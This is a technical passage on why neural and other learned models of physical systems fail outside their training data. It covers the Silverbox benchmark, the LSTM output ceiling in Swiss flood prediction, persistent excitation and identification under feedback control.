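A ReLU network can also mispredict a linear system. In a second theorem, Xu and colleagues showed that the network learns a linear function everywhere if the training data cover every direction from the origin and the number of examples grows without limit. In their experiments, errors outside the training range were much larger when some inputs had only one sign or when one input never changed. Engineering logs often have such gaps. If the room stays at 23 °C throughout a recording, the data contain no information about the effect of room temperature. An ordinary linear model couldn't learn that effect either, but it can extrapolate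 a linear system from data on one side of the origin if the inputs vary independently.

The same study tested other activation functions in place of ReLU. Tanh networks extrapolated well only when the true function was a tanh and the training range was wide enough. Networks that used squaring as the activation extrapolated a quadratic function well with two layers but not with four, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

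### The Silverbox benchmark

The Silverbox is an electronic circuit that behaves like a mass on a stiffening spring, with one voltage representing the force and another the displacement. It is a Duffing oscillator, like the system in Schoukens and Ljung's experiment. Noël and Schoukens (2018), in *Grey-box State-space Identification of Nonlinear Mechanical Vibrations*, describe it with the equation

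M y″ + C y′ + K y + c₁y² + c₂y³ = u

Here u is the force, y the displacement, y′ the velocity and y″ the acceleration. M is the mass, C the damping and K the ordinary stiffness of the spring. The cubic term dominates the nonlinear part of the force, and the small quadratic term makes the spring slightly asymmetric.

The training data come from ten recordings of a constant-amplitude multisine, which is a sum of many sine waves with random phases. The test signal is random noise that grows steadily stronger over 40,400 samples, or about 66 seconds. In roughly the last third of the test, the output goes beyond the values in the training data.

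Most of the results below come from three papers. *Deep Convolutional Networks in System Identification* (Andersson, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) tested three networks and collected results from earlier work. *Structured state-space models are deep Wiener models* (Bonassi, Andersson and colleagues, 2023) tested four networks that alternate linear dynamic layers with simple nonlinear functions. The table includes S5, which did best of the four on the full test. *Nonlinear state-space identification using deep encoder networks* (Beintema, Toth and Schoukens, 2020) tested a tanh network with an added linear path from input to output. The linear path keeps rising after the tanh part has leveled off, so this network also continues in a straight line far from the data. The ReLU state-space model is from *A guided residual search for nonlinear state-space identification*.

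All values are RMSEs in millivolts for free-running predictions.

| Model | Familiar amplitudes | Samples in that part | Full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic polynomial state-space model | Not reported | – | 0.26 |
| State-space model with sigmoids (S-shaped functions like tanh) | 0.24 | First 30,000 | 0.34 |
| ReLU state-space model | 0.31 | Not stated | 1.13 |
| Local linear models | 0.7 | First 25,000 | 1.3 |
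| Tanh network with linear path | 0.32 | Not stated | 1.4 |
| S5 | 0.73 | First 25,000 | 3.56 |
| LSTM | 0.31 | First 25,000 | 3.98 |
| ReLU network on past inputs and outputs | 0.75 | First 25,000 | 4.08 |
| Convolutional network | 0.75 | First 25,000 | 4.88 |
| Wiener–Schetzen model | 1.9 | 400 to 30,000 | 9.2 |
| Linear model | Not reported | – | 13.7 |

The choice of segment affects the comparison. The LSTM's error is 0.31 mV over the first 25,000 samples but 0.58 mV over the first 30,000, because the additional 5,000 samples include some unfamiliar amplitudes. The full test averages easy and hard parts together, which hides how large the errors become near the end. Andersson and colleagues give errors for all three ranges, so readers can calculate the error in each part separately.

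| Part of the test | LSTM | ReLU network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 25,000 samples | 0.31 mV | 0.75 mV | 0.75 mV |
| Next 5,000 | 1.2 mV | 1.6 mV | 2.3 mV |
| Last 10,400 | 7.8 mV | 7.9 mV | 9.4 mV |

The LSTM's error was less than half the ReLU network's at amplitudes within the training range. The two errors were nearly equal at the largest amplitudes, so the LSTM's accuracy within the range did not predict its accuracy outside it.

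The Silverbox also helps to separate range shift from input-pattern shift. *A guided residual search* reports that the ReLU state-space model had an error of 0.33 mV on an unseen multisine recording, 0.31 mV on noise at familiar amplitudes and 1.13 mV on the full noise test. The network with the linear path had errors of 0.36, 0.32 and 1.40 mV on the same three tests. Neither model lost accuracy when the signal changed from multisine to noise at familiar amplitudes, but both had much larger errors when the noise went beyond those amplitudes. The change of signal was probably mild, though, because both signals are irregular mixtures of many frequencies. Long periods with a heater switched off differ much more from a log of frequent switching.

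Differences between the rows reflect more than the type of model. Weber and Gühmann (2021), in *Non-Autoregressive vs Autoregressive Neural Networks for System Identification*, tested a gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM. Its error on the full test was 0.96 mV, about a quarter of the LSTM's. The two networks differed in training procedure and in the search for good settings, as well as in structure.

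The sigmoid state-space model is an exception among the models built from S-shaped functions, because its error rose only from 0.24 to 0.34 mV. Its functions must eventually level off, but they do so gradually, so a model that fits the spring's curve well may continue it correctly for some distance before flattening. The Silverbox tests only a moderate step beyond the training data.

### Why cubic models did well, and when they would fail

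The cubic state-space model had a lower error on the full test than the LSTM had on the familiar part alone. The state-space model's polynomial terms go up to the third power, as do those in the circuit's equation, so training at small amplitudes could find coefficients that remained correct at large ones. Weber and Gühmann give the same explanation and list a neural network with an added cubic term, which had an error of 0.33 mV. They warn that success in extrapolation on one system does not carry over to all others.

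The grey-box model of Noël and Schoukens contained exactly the quadratic and cubic terms in the equation, and it had 13 parameters instead of the 37 in the cubic state-space model. The grey-box model's error on the test data was still slightly larger, which they attribute to poor predictions in the extrapolation region.

The position of the polynomial in the model also matters. A Wiener–Schetzen model filters the input and then applies a polynomial to the result. In the Silverbox, the cubic force feeds back into the motion that produces it. The Wiener–Schetzen model has no such feedback, and its error rose from 1.9 to 9.2 mV.

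Many physical systems level off instead of getting stiffer. For example, a fully open valve passes no more water, however strong the command. If the true response is tanh y, a least-squares cubic fitted between −1 and 1 is about 0.98y − 0.23y³, which is never wrong by more than 0.01 in that range. But it predicts 0.15 at y = 2, where the true value is 0.96, and −3.2 at y = 3, where the true value is 1.0. A tanh network would probably do better on this system, though it did worse than the cubic on the Silverbox.

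Noël and Schoukens also modeled a steel beam that bends enough for its stiffness to change. They tried polynomials of increasing degree, and a fifth-degree polynomial gave the lowest error on validation data. Its cubic coefficient is positive, but its fifth-power coefficient is negative. The polynomial can describe the measured motion accurately. At large enough displacements beyond the measured range, however, the fifth-power term outweighs all the others, and the polynomial predicts a physically impossible force that pushes the beam further away from rest.

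### How far a smooth function allows extrapolation

The Silverbox results show that extrapolation can work but not when to expect it. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, prove that extrapolation is possible for holomorphic functions and calculate how far it can go. A holomorphic function is so smooth that a power series describes it around every point, and the series also works for complex numbers. The function's singularities limit how far extrapolation can go. These are points where the function breaks down, for example because of a division by zero.

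With one variable and training data between −1 and 1, the condition depends on the largest ellipse in the complex plane that has its foci at −1 and 1 and no singularity inside. Extrapolation to the interval from −ω to ω is possible if that interval lies inside this ellipse. The function 1/(1 + x²) is smooth for every real x, but it has singularities at i and −i. Its ellipse therefore reaches only to about 1.41 on the real axis, and the guarantee ends there. The spring's force y + y³ has no singularities, so this condition sets no limit for it.

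Small errors in the data add a second restriction. For a polynomial of degree n, the error can grow by a factor of up to about n ζⁿ, where

ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1)

At ω = 1.5, ζ is about 2.6, so each additional degree multiplies the possible error by more than 2.6. Keeping the degree low limits this growth, but the approximation then improves much more slowly.

With many variables, Adcock and colleagues measure how rough the function is in each one. Let B be the sum of these roughness values and ε the total allowance in their definition of smoothness. If every variable may go beyond its training range by the same factor ω, the main condition is

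ζ^(2/p − 1) < 1 + ε/B

Apart from noise and a logarithmic factor, the largest error in the extended range falls in proportion to m^(1 − 1/p), where m is the number of training examples and p is between 0 and 1. With a smaller p, the error falls faster as examples are added, but the extended range is shorter.

One of their test functions has 32 variables and an ε/B of about 1.24. Its guarantee ends at ω = 1.343, where the guaranteed speed of learning falls to zero. For a training range of 20 to 30 °C, that factor would allow predictions from 18.3 to 31.7 °C. If the error must fall in proportion to 1/m (p = 0.5), ω can be at most 1.036, which gives a range of 19.8 to 30.2 °C.

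The guarantee is conservative. In the experiments, polynomials still became more accurate with more data at ω = 1.6 and 1.8, which was possible because the nearest singularity is at −3. How far extrapolation can work can also differ greatly between variables. In a standard formula for the weight of an aircraft wing, singularities limit one variable to 2.1 times its training range and another to 9 times.

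More data helped less outside the training range than inside it. Adcock and colleagues trained ordinary tanh networks on a formula for an electronic circuit. Their results imply that doubling the data reduced the error by about 24% within the training range and by about 12% when the networks were tested on a range 1.3 times as wide.

The theorem for networks does not cover the ordinary networks used in these experiments. It applies to specially constructed tanh networks whose hidden weights can take only certain values, and the designer must know in advance how far the test will extend. The proofs also assume that training examples are drawn uniformly at random from the whole range, whereas most of a thermostat's readings are close to its target. The theorems bound the error of a single evaluation of the function, not the error that builds up in a free-running prediction.

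Smoothness is the hardest assumption to check, because the data may contain no sign that it fails. If a safety switch turns off a heater at 35 °C, the heater's response jumps at that temperature and is not holomorphic there. A log that stops at 30 °C would look the same with or without the switch.

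## Why an LSTM's predictions have a ceiling

An LSTM cannot predict above a fixed maximum, which can be calculated from its trained weights. In a study of Swiss rivers, this ceiling was lower than some of the floods in the training data. The predictions also levelled off well below the ceiling because of how the network's gates responded to heavy rain.

### Calculating the ceiling

Because h(t) = o(t) ⊙ tanh(c(t)), each of an LSTM's hidden values is between −1 and 1. A linear output layer multiplies the n hidden values by weights and adds a bias b:

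y(t) = b + w₁h₁(t) + w₂h₂(t) + … + wₙhₙ(t)

The prediction is highest when each hidden value with a positive weight is close to 1 and each one with a negative weight is close to −1. Every term then adds the absolute value of its weight. Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, derive the limit in this way:

y(t) < b + |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|

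With weights of 3, −2, 4 and 1 and a bias of 0.5, the ceiling is 0.5 + 3 + 2 + 4 + 1 = 10.5 and the floor is 0.5 − 3 − 2 − 4 − 1 = −9.5.

Engineers usually rescale the training data by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so the last step is to convert the ceiling back to physical units. If the training temperatures had a mean of 25 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, a ceiling of 10.5 would correspond to 25 + 2 × 10.5 = 46 °C, and the floor would be 6 °C.

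The formula applies to any LSTM whose output layer is linear and receives only the hidden values. Stacking LSTM layers doesn't change this, because only the last layer feeds the output. If the output layer is a small ReLU or tanh network, the predictions still have a ceiling, but the formula no longer gives its value. A direct linear path from the inputs to the output, like the one in Beintema and colleagues' Silverbox network, removes the ceiling. A model that predicts the change in temperature at each step has a ceiling on that change but not on the temperature.

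The formula does not tie the ceiling to the largest value in the training data. Training increases the weights only as far as doing so reduces the average error. Kratzert and colleagues trained one LSTM on all 531 US catchments in their study (areas of land that each drain to a given point on a river) and a separate LSTM on each catchment. During the ten-year test period, 10 daily flows were above the joint network's ceiling, while more than 6,000 were above the ceilings of the separate networks. Kratzert and colleagues attribute the difference to the joint network's more varied training data. The joint network also had 256 hidden units and the separate ones only 8 to 32, so its ceiling was a sum of many more terms.

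### Swiss rivers under extreme rain

In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks* (2025), Baste, Klotz and colleagues tested how LSTMs behave near the ceiling. They trained five LSTMs with 64 hidden units each on ten years of data from 196 Swiss catchments and averaged the results. The networks predicted each day's river flow from the past year's rain, temperature, sunshine and snow cover, and from 22 fixed properties of the catchment, such as its slope and soil. The inputs did not include past river flows. Hydrologists often express flow as a depth of water spread over the catchment, in millimeters a day, so they can compare it directly with rainfall.

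The comparison model was a hybrid built on HBV, a standard hydrological model that represents a catchment as a set of connected water stores. An LSTM set 210 parameters each day for 16 versions of HBV, and the hybrid averaged their flows. On ordinary test data, the plain LSTM did better, with a median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.84 against the hybrid's 0.79. On this scale, 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow.

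Baste and colleagues then replaced real rain with design rainfall, the amounts engineers use to plan dams and drains. Switzerland's weather service estimates how much rain falls over one, three or five days in a storm that occurs on average once in 50, 100 or 300 years. The researchers inserted these amounts at 201 very wet dates in 25 catchments. The real rain on those dates was between 34 and 139 mm.

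The calculated ceiling was 73 mm a day, averaged over the five networks. The largest flood in the training data was 183 mm a day, on a small stream in central Switzerland in August 2005, and flows were above 73 mm on 66 days of the training period. The highest prediction in the experiment was 60 mm, for a day with 304 mm of rain. Even 1,000 mm of rain a day for three or five days in a row did not produce a higher one.

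The network may have failed to reproduce floods in its own training data because they were so rare. The 66 flood days made up about 0.01% of the data, so larger weights may have reduced the error on floods but increased it on ordinary days. Training a network to minimize squared error also pushes its predictions toward the average outcome. If similar weather records preceded floods of very different sizes, the best prediction by this measure is below the largest of them. Baste and colleagues list rarity, the squared-error measure and noisy data as possible causes but could not determine which mattered most.

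### A flattening response to heavier rain

Predictions rose more and more slowly as they approached the ceiling, which makes it a bigger problem than if they had risen normally until they reached it. The table shows how much rainfall and predicted peak flow increased from the 50-year to the 300-year one-day storm.

| Events | Rain | LSTM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three catchments with the highest flows | +39% | +6% | +51% |
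| The highest-flow event in each of the 25 catchments | +43% | +25% | +48% |

In the first row, the LSTM's peak flow per millimeter of rain fell by about a quarter. Hydrologists generally expect the share of rain that reaches the river to stay the same or increase in heavier storms, because wet soil absorbs less. In catchments where little rain reaches the river, predictions stayed far from the ceiling and the flattening was weak or absent. The gap between the LSTM and the hybrid was also smaller for three-day storms and smaller still for five-day storms, which deliver the same water more gradually.

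The hybrid's predictions rose roughly in proportion to the rain because HBV's stores release water in proportion to what they hold. The LSTM inside the hybrid also saturated, but this only limited the parameters it passed to HBV. The extra rain still flowed through the stores into the river.

These results do not show that the hybrid was accurate, because the storms were hypothetical and there were no measured flows to compare with. If the share of rain reaching the river does increase, a proportional response is also too low. The hybrid's highest prediction was 144 mm a day, also below the training maximum of 183 mm. On real flow peaks, its percentage errors were larger than the LSTM's.

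Baste and colleagues warn that changing only the rainfall breaks its normal relationship with temperature and sunshine. The flattening could therefore be partly a response to this unfamiliar combination rather than to extreme rain itself. To reduce this risk, they chose days that were already very wet. The design values also describe rain at a single weather station, while the networks were trained on averages over whole catchments. The ceiling of 73 mm follows from the weights alone, so neither problem affects it.

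### Gates closed before the memory was full

The simplest explanation for the flattening would be that the LSTM's memory saturated. When a memory value c is large, tanh(c) is close to 1, so increasing c further barely changes the output. Baste and colleagues counted a unit as saturated when tanh(c) was at least 0.9 or at most −0.9, meaning c was at least about 1.47 or at most about −1.47.

Many units remained unsaturated. In the catchment of Pollegio-Campagna, the one-day storms saturated at most 32 of the 64 units, whether the rainfall was the 50-, 100- or 300-year amount. In the three-day storms, the maximum rose to between 50 and 52. Even 1,000 mm of rain in one day did not come close to saturating all the units.

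One day is often too short for an LSTM unit to saturate. Each daily step adds i(t) ⊙ g(t) to the memory. The input gate i(t) is below 1 and the candidate value g(t) is between −1 and 1, so a single step can add at most 1 to a memory value. A unit that starts near zero can therefore reach a tanh(c) of at most 0.76 on the first day, however much it rains, and needs at least two days to count as saturated.

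The input gate can also close as rain increases. In an invented example, suppose one unit's input gate is σ(2 − 0.04r) and its candidate value is tanh(0.02r), where r is the day's rain in millimeters.

| Rain (mm) | Input gate | Candidate value | Amount added to memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

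A 200 mm storm adds almost nothing to this unit's memory, even though the memory could hold much more. Training on days with up to 40 mm of rain would not reveal the problem, because the amount added increases with rainfall throughout that range.

Baste and colleagues found this kind of behavior in most of the one-day storms. Either the input gate kept the new rain out of the memory, or the forget gate discarded most of what the memory already held. Baste and colleagues report the number of saturated units but not the gate values, so it is unclear how much each gate contributed.

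### Larger networks, more rivers and other remedies

Baste and colleagues also trained networks with more hidden units and added 531 US catchments to the training data. All flows in the table are in millimeters a day.

| Hidden units | Training catchments | Highest flow in training | Ceiling | Highest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Swiss | 183 | 73 | 60 |
| 256 | Swiss | 183 | 120 | 76 |
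| 64 | Swiss and US | 299 | 115 | 84 |
| 256 | Swiss and US | 299 | 193 | 110 |

A larger network and more varied training data both raised the highest prediction, but the ceiling rose much more. Quadrupling the number of units raised the Swiss network's ceiling by 64% but its highest prediction by only 27%. Each new unit adds its weight to the calculated ceiling, but a prediction reaches that ceiling only if every unit is at its extreme at the same time. Adding the US catchments to the 64-unit network's training data raised the highest prediction by 40%, so more varied data helped more than a larger network did. The comparison is not exact, because the networks trained on both countries received fewer weather inputs and catchment properties.

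Baste and colleagues report a ceiling of 193 mm for the largest network, which is above the Swiss maximum of 183 mm, although they write in their discussion that it was still below. The highest prediction, however, was 110 mm, far below the largest floods in either country, and the response to heavier rain still flattened.

Three other remedies did little or made things worse. The first was a new error measure that gave extra weight to the largest error. It raised the ceiling to 101 mm according to the text of Baste and colleagues' paper, or 110 mm according to their table. But the predictions for the 300-year storm in the three catchments with the highest flows rose by only 1 to 5 mm, and the median efficiency on ordinary data fell from 0.84 to 0.75.

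The second remedy was the sLSTM, a newer design whose input and forget gates use an exponential function, so their values can keep rising. Its ceiling was lower, at 66 mm, and so were its predictions for the three catchments. The sLSTM has the same kind of ceiling because it divides its memory by a running total of the gate values, which keeps the hidden values between −1 and 1. Finally, the researchers replaced the tanh in the last LSTM equation with a function that has no upper limit, but training became unstable.

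### Why an earlier test favored LSTMs

Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, had reached a more favorable conclusion. They trained an LSTM on 498 US catchments, using only years in which the highest flow was no rarer than a five-year flood, and tested it on years with rarer floods. They compared it with a mass-conserving LSTM, which accounts for all the water that enters it, and with two conventional models, the Sacramento model and the US National Water Model.

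The LSTM had the highest median efficiency in the withheld years, at 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the mass-conserving LSTM, 0.67 for the National Water Model and 0.66 for the Sacramento model. The LSTM also had the smallest average error on flood peaks, except for floods with return periods of 25 to 100 years, where the National Water Model was slightly better. The National Water Model had an advantage because its developers had not excluded extreme years when fitting it. Frame and colleagues rejected the common belief that data-driven models become unreliable in extreme events.

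The LSTM did well only relative to the other three models. All four were less accurate on the rarer floods, and the LSTM typically underestimated the highest 2% of flows by 17%.

The two studies are compatible because their tests differ. Frame and colleagues withheld floods that were extreme for their own catchment but not necessarily for the whole data set. A flood of 40 mm a day might be unprecedented on a dry plain but ordinary in wet mountains, and a single network trained on both has the same ceiling for both. Many of the withheld floods may therefore have been well below the ceiling. By contrast, the 304 mm storm in the Swiss experiment exceeded the heaviest daily rain anywhere in the training data, 234 mm.

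Frame and colleagues also used real storms, in which rain, temperature and sunshine were consistent with each other, and compared the predictions with measured flows. Their test is therefore better evidence of accuracy in floods that have happened, while the Swiss test is better evidence of how the model responds to storms beyond the record. Baste and colleagues also object that leaving known floods out of the training data is unrealistic, because no forecaster would do so.

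The mass-conserving LSTM has no fixed ceiling, because its memory holds amounts of water in millimeters and its output does not pass through tanh. It still did worse than the ordinary LSTM on the withheld floods, so removing the ceiling was not enough to improve the predictions in that test.

*Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (2025) repeated the test design of Frame and colleagues with hybrid models. The hybrids performed about as well as the LSTM in most cases. In the most extreme cases, they had slightly lower errors and predicted higher peaks.

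### Evidence from 2026

Newer comparisons with real floods also favor hybrids at the extremes. *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation* (Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues, 2026) compared a hybrid based on HBV with an LSTM that predicts hourly flow. Overall accuracy was similar, with a median efficiency of 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.73 for the LSTM. For floods with a return period of 100 years or more, the LSTM's typical error in peak height was 59%, and the hybrid's was about a third lower. The ceiling may explain only part of this difference, because the two models also used different rainfall data, and the hybrid divided catchments into smaller areas while the LSTM treated each as a whole.

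In *HydroTuring*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether hydrological models obey basic physical laws, including a published LSTM from the line of research behind a global flood-forecasting system. They increased a storm in steps, up to ten times the largest one in the test record. The LSTM turned only 35 mm (7%) of the 526 mm of added rain into river flow. The soil in the test could hold at most 320 mm, so it could not have absorbed all of the missing water. A simple reference model that exactly conserves water turned between 56% and 100% of the added rain into flow.

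A hybrid model passed this test but failed six others, so its physical equations did not make it reliable in every respect. Li and colleagues had to supply substitute values for several of the LSTM's inputs and ran it as an average catchment, so the 7% does not describe the operational forecasting system.

Training several LSTMs and checking whether they agree may not reveal the ceiling. In *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, Gallant and Wilson (2026) tested ten LSTMs on flows in western Canada. For flows above the training record, the errors were about 18 times as large as the disagreement between the networks suggested. Networks with similar ceilings could agree closely on a prediction that is far too low.

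### What carries over to heated rooms and machines

The ceiling follows from the LSTM's equations, so it exists whether the network predicts river flow, a room's temperature, a motor's speed or a battery's voltage. The trained weights determine whether the ceiling is low enough to matter. River flow is especially difficult because the largest floods are many times larger than the flow on an ordinary day. The highest room temperatures are much closer to everyday ones, so a network trained to predict room temperature is less likely to have a ceiling below the highest values in its training data.

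Suppose the narrower greenhouse training set had a mean of 25 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C (Rasheed and colleagues' actual values may differ). The hottest test temperature, 33.3 °C, would then be 4.15 standard deviations above the mean. In a network with 64 hidden units and a bias of zero, the ceiling would be above that temperature if the weights had an average absolute value above 0.065. The ceiling may well have played no part in the greenhouse errors, but checking this would require the actual weights.

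On the Silverbox circuit, the LSTM had large errors at high amplitudes, but a ReLU network, which has no ceiling, had almost the same error. A ceiling is therefore not needed to explain the LSTM's errors there either.

The gate behavior is less certain to carry over, because it depends on what each network has learned. Rain has no firm upper limit, and outdoor temperature and motor load can also go far beyond the values in a training log. A heater command cannot if the log includes full power, because the heater's power cannot exceed 100%. The greenhouse LSTM also received recent temperatures as input, while the Swiss networks had no equivalent. These readings could help it follow a rising temperature or push its gates into an unfamiliar range. A flattening response can also be correct in a machine, as with the fully open valve.

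Rasheed and colleagues could check their LSTM without new recordings. They could give it ten readings of 25 °C with the heater and fans off, repeat this at 30 °C, 35 °C and 40 °C, and compare the predictions for the next minute. A box with its fans off should cool only a little in a minute, so each prediction should be almost 5 °C higher than the one before. If the increases shrink, they could look at the gate and memory values at each temperature to see whether closed gates or saturated units are responsible.

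## Why unfamiliar control sequences mislead a model

In the greenhouse's Scenario 5, nearly all the temperatures were familiar, but the heater stayed off for unusually long periods. A model can fail in such a test because several models may fit the training log equally well, making similar predictions for control sequences like the recorded ones but different predictions for others. Training produces one of these models, and the log has no data that would show whether it is the right one.

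### An hour of cooling that the log never contained

Suppose a heated box contains air that cools within minutes and thick walls that cool over hours. When the heater has been off for k minutes, the box is warmer than the room by

5 × 0.8ᵏ + 5 × 0.995ᵏ

The first term is the contribution from the air and the second is from the walls. In the training log, the heater never stays off for more than ten minutes, so the walls hardly cool. A simpler model, 5 × 0.8ᵏ + 5, treats the walls as permanently warm and fits this log well.

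| Minutes with heater off | True excess (°C) | Simpler model (°C) | Error (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.51 | 6.64 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 5.29 | 5.54 | 0.24 |
| 60 | 3.70 | 5.00 | 1.30 |
| 180 | 2.03 | 5.00 | 2.97 |

Under the conditions the log covers, the model's error is at most half the uncertainty of the greenhouse sensor, but after an hour of cooling it is more than twice that uncertainty. More ten-minute pauses would help only by averaging out sensor noise, whereas one three-hour pause would directly show the walls cooling. The log lacks excitation, meaning control inputs varied enough to reveal how the system behaves, just as the Padua building data lacked any day when the heating paused at noon.

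Random commands can also leave gaps in the training data. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) trained models of a simulated cart with a hinged pole on random commands alone, which never brought the pole close to balancing upright. A planner using such a model could swing the pole up but not keep it upright.

### A rank condition for enough variety

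For linear systems, a condition called persistent excitation defines exactly when the inputs have enough variety. It uses a table of the T recorded inputs, called a Hankel matrix, with k rows. The first row runs from u(0) to u(T−k), and each row below starts one step later, so the last runs from u(k−1) to u(T−1). The input is persistently exciting of order k if the matrix has full row rank, which means that no row is a weighted sum of the others.

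Five inputs are enough to show the difference between three signals.

| Input | Three shifted rows | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Constant: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| Alternating: 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| Single pulse: 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) | 3 |

When a heater alternates between on and off at every step, each command equals the one two steps earlier. The third row of the signal's Hankel matrix therefore repeats the first, so the signal is persistently exciting only of order 2. Such training data cannot separate the effects of the two commands, and the rules x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) and x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t−2) fit it equally well. If the heater later runs for two steps on and two steps off, u(t−2) is always the opposite of u(t), so the second rule adds heat exactly when the heater is off.

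Willems and colleagues' fundamental lemma applies to a linear system with n state variables and m inputs, where the inputs can steer the system to any state. If the logged input is persistently exciting of order n + L, every possible stretch of L steps is a weighted sum of L-step stretches in the log, whatever state the recording started from (Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel, 2025, *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma*). The log needs at least (n + L)(m + 1) − 1 readings to reach that order.

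For a ten-step ARX model of the greenhouse, n is 10, and L is 11 to cover ten past readings and the next one. With the heater and the fan as inputs, the required order is 21 and the minimum is 62 readings, or about an hour. Noise raises the requirement, but the greenhouse data covered about 53 hours, so length alone was probably not the problem. A long recording can still fall short of the required order, since a constant input has order 1 no matter how long it lasts.

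A particular system may need less excitation than the lemma requires. If the simple heated box starts at x = 0 and the heater stays at u = 1, the temperatures 0, 1 and 1.9 are enough to calculate both coefficients. If the box starts at x = 10, the same input keeps it at 10, and every pair of coefficients with 10a + b = 10 fits the data. Shakouri and colleagues proved that persistent excitation of order n + L is necessary as well as sufficient for an input that must work on every controllable system from every starting state. *A note on input signal generators* (2026) gives a stricter limit for systems with one input. If the order is below L, the log is not enough to determine the system's L-step behavior, whatever the starting state.

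Engineers who log a machine in separate sessions usually have several short recordings, which can also be used together. *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension to Multiple Datasets* (2020) covers this case.

The rank condition shows whether information is present but not how much, so a log can meet it through variations too small to distinguish from sensor noise. It is also a poor guide for nonlinear systems. An irregular on-off signal can reach a high order without running the heater at half power. That doesn't matter for a linear system, but if the heater's effect is not proportional to its power, the log contains no data on the effect at intermediate power levels.

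### How feedback hides the effect of the heater

Most machines and buildings run under a controller, which calculates each command from recent measurements. This can hide the effect of the command completely. Suppose a controller regulates the heated box with

u(t) = −0.2x(t)

The controller sets the heater 0.2 units below its resting power for every degree above the resting temperature. The true rule is x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t), so the temperature follows x(t+1) = 0.7x(t). A model x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) fits perfectly whenever a − 0.2b = 0.7. The table shows three such models and the steady temperature each predicts if someone disconnects the controller and holds the heater at u = 1.

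| a | b | Prediction under the controller | Settling temperature at u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.7x | 10 °C above rest |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.7x | At rest |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.7x | 2 °C below rest |

The first model is correct. In the second, the heater has no effect, and in the third, it cools the box. The range of temperatures in the log is unrelated to how the models differ.

Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, give this example in general form, with any proportional controller and random disturbances. They point out that knowing the controller's setting, here −0.2, does not help, but knowing one of the model's coefficients does. If a separate cooling test shows that a = 0.9, then b must be 1.

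Random draughts would not solve the problem. They would make the temperature and heater power vary irregularly, but each command would still be exactly −0.2 times the temperature. The input alone might pass the rank test, but the lemma's guarantee would not apply because the lemma assumes no unmeasured disturbances.

An engineer who instead fits temperature directly to heater power at the same moment gets x = −5u, which suggests that heating makes the box colder. This equation is just the controller's rule, u = −0.2x, solved for x. Gustavsson and colleagues describe the same result for correlation and spectral methods that don't require causes to come before effects.

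A separate test set, the standard safeguard in machine learning, cannot reveal the error if its data come from the same controller, because all three models will again predict perfectly. Gustavsson and colleagues make a similar point about richer models. When the controller is fixed, linear and noise-free, the log alone is not enough to establish that the fitted model is the right one.

The problem is still relevant to thermal equipment. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives an example of a process whose two parameters can be determined uniquely when the input varies freely, but not necessarily when a controller sets it. Whether they can be determined under control depends on what the engineer knows about the controller and which signals the engineer can vary.

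### How to restore the missing information

The simplest remedy is to add a small varying signal v(t) to the controller's command, so that u(t) = −0.2x(t) + v(t). The three models then predict 0.7x(t) + bv(t). When v is 0.5, the signal raises the true model's prediction by 0.5 °C, leaves the second's unchanged and lowers the third's by 0.5 °C, so the next measurement shows which is right. Gustavsson and colleagues proved that adding independent, sufficiently varied signals to every input makes the system identifiable under any linear feedback, provided the model can represent the system.

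Changing the thermostat's target has the same effect. With a target r, measured from the resting temperature, the controller applies u(t) = −0.2(x(t) − r(t)). Raising r by 5 °C adds one unit of heater power, whatever the current temperature.

Another option is to switch between controllers. If half the log comes from u = −0.2x and half from u = −0.5x, the temperature falls to 0.7x at each step in the first half and 0.4x in the second. The coefficients must satisfy

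a − 0.2b = 0.7 and a − 0.5b = 0.4

The only solution is a = 0.9 and b = 1. A system with one input and one measured output requires at least two suitably different controllers. A system with a heater, a fan and a single thermometer requires at least three. *Switching Control for Parameter Identifiability of Uncertain Systems* (2015) shows that switching among a finite number of fixed linear controllers is generally enough to identify the unknown parameters, even when they can take any value in a continuous range.

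A delay in the controller can help without any added signal. With u(t) = −0.2x(t−1), the temperature follows

x(t+1) = ax(t) − 0.2bx(t−1)

The two coefficients now apply to different temperatures. Disturbances make those temperatures vary separately, so training can find both a and b. If the model also uses x(t−1) as an input, training can no longer separate the direct effect of that temperature from the effect of the heater. For an ARX model with ten past temperatures and ten past commands, the controller's delay would have to be at least ten steps.

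In *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems*, Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković state the general principle that noise alone can supply the information needed to identify a model if the controller is complex enough relative to that model. An added signal then only shortens the experiment. They also show that systems with several controlled variables do not always need a separate test signal for every target. Gustavsson and colleagues note that these conditions are difficult to check because doing so requires knowing how many past steps the real system depends on.

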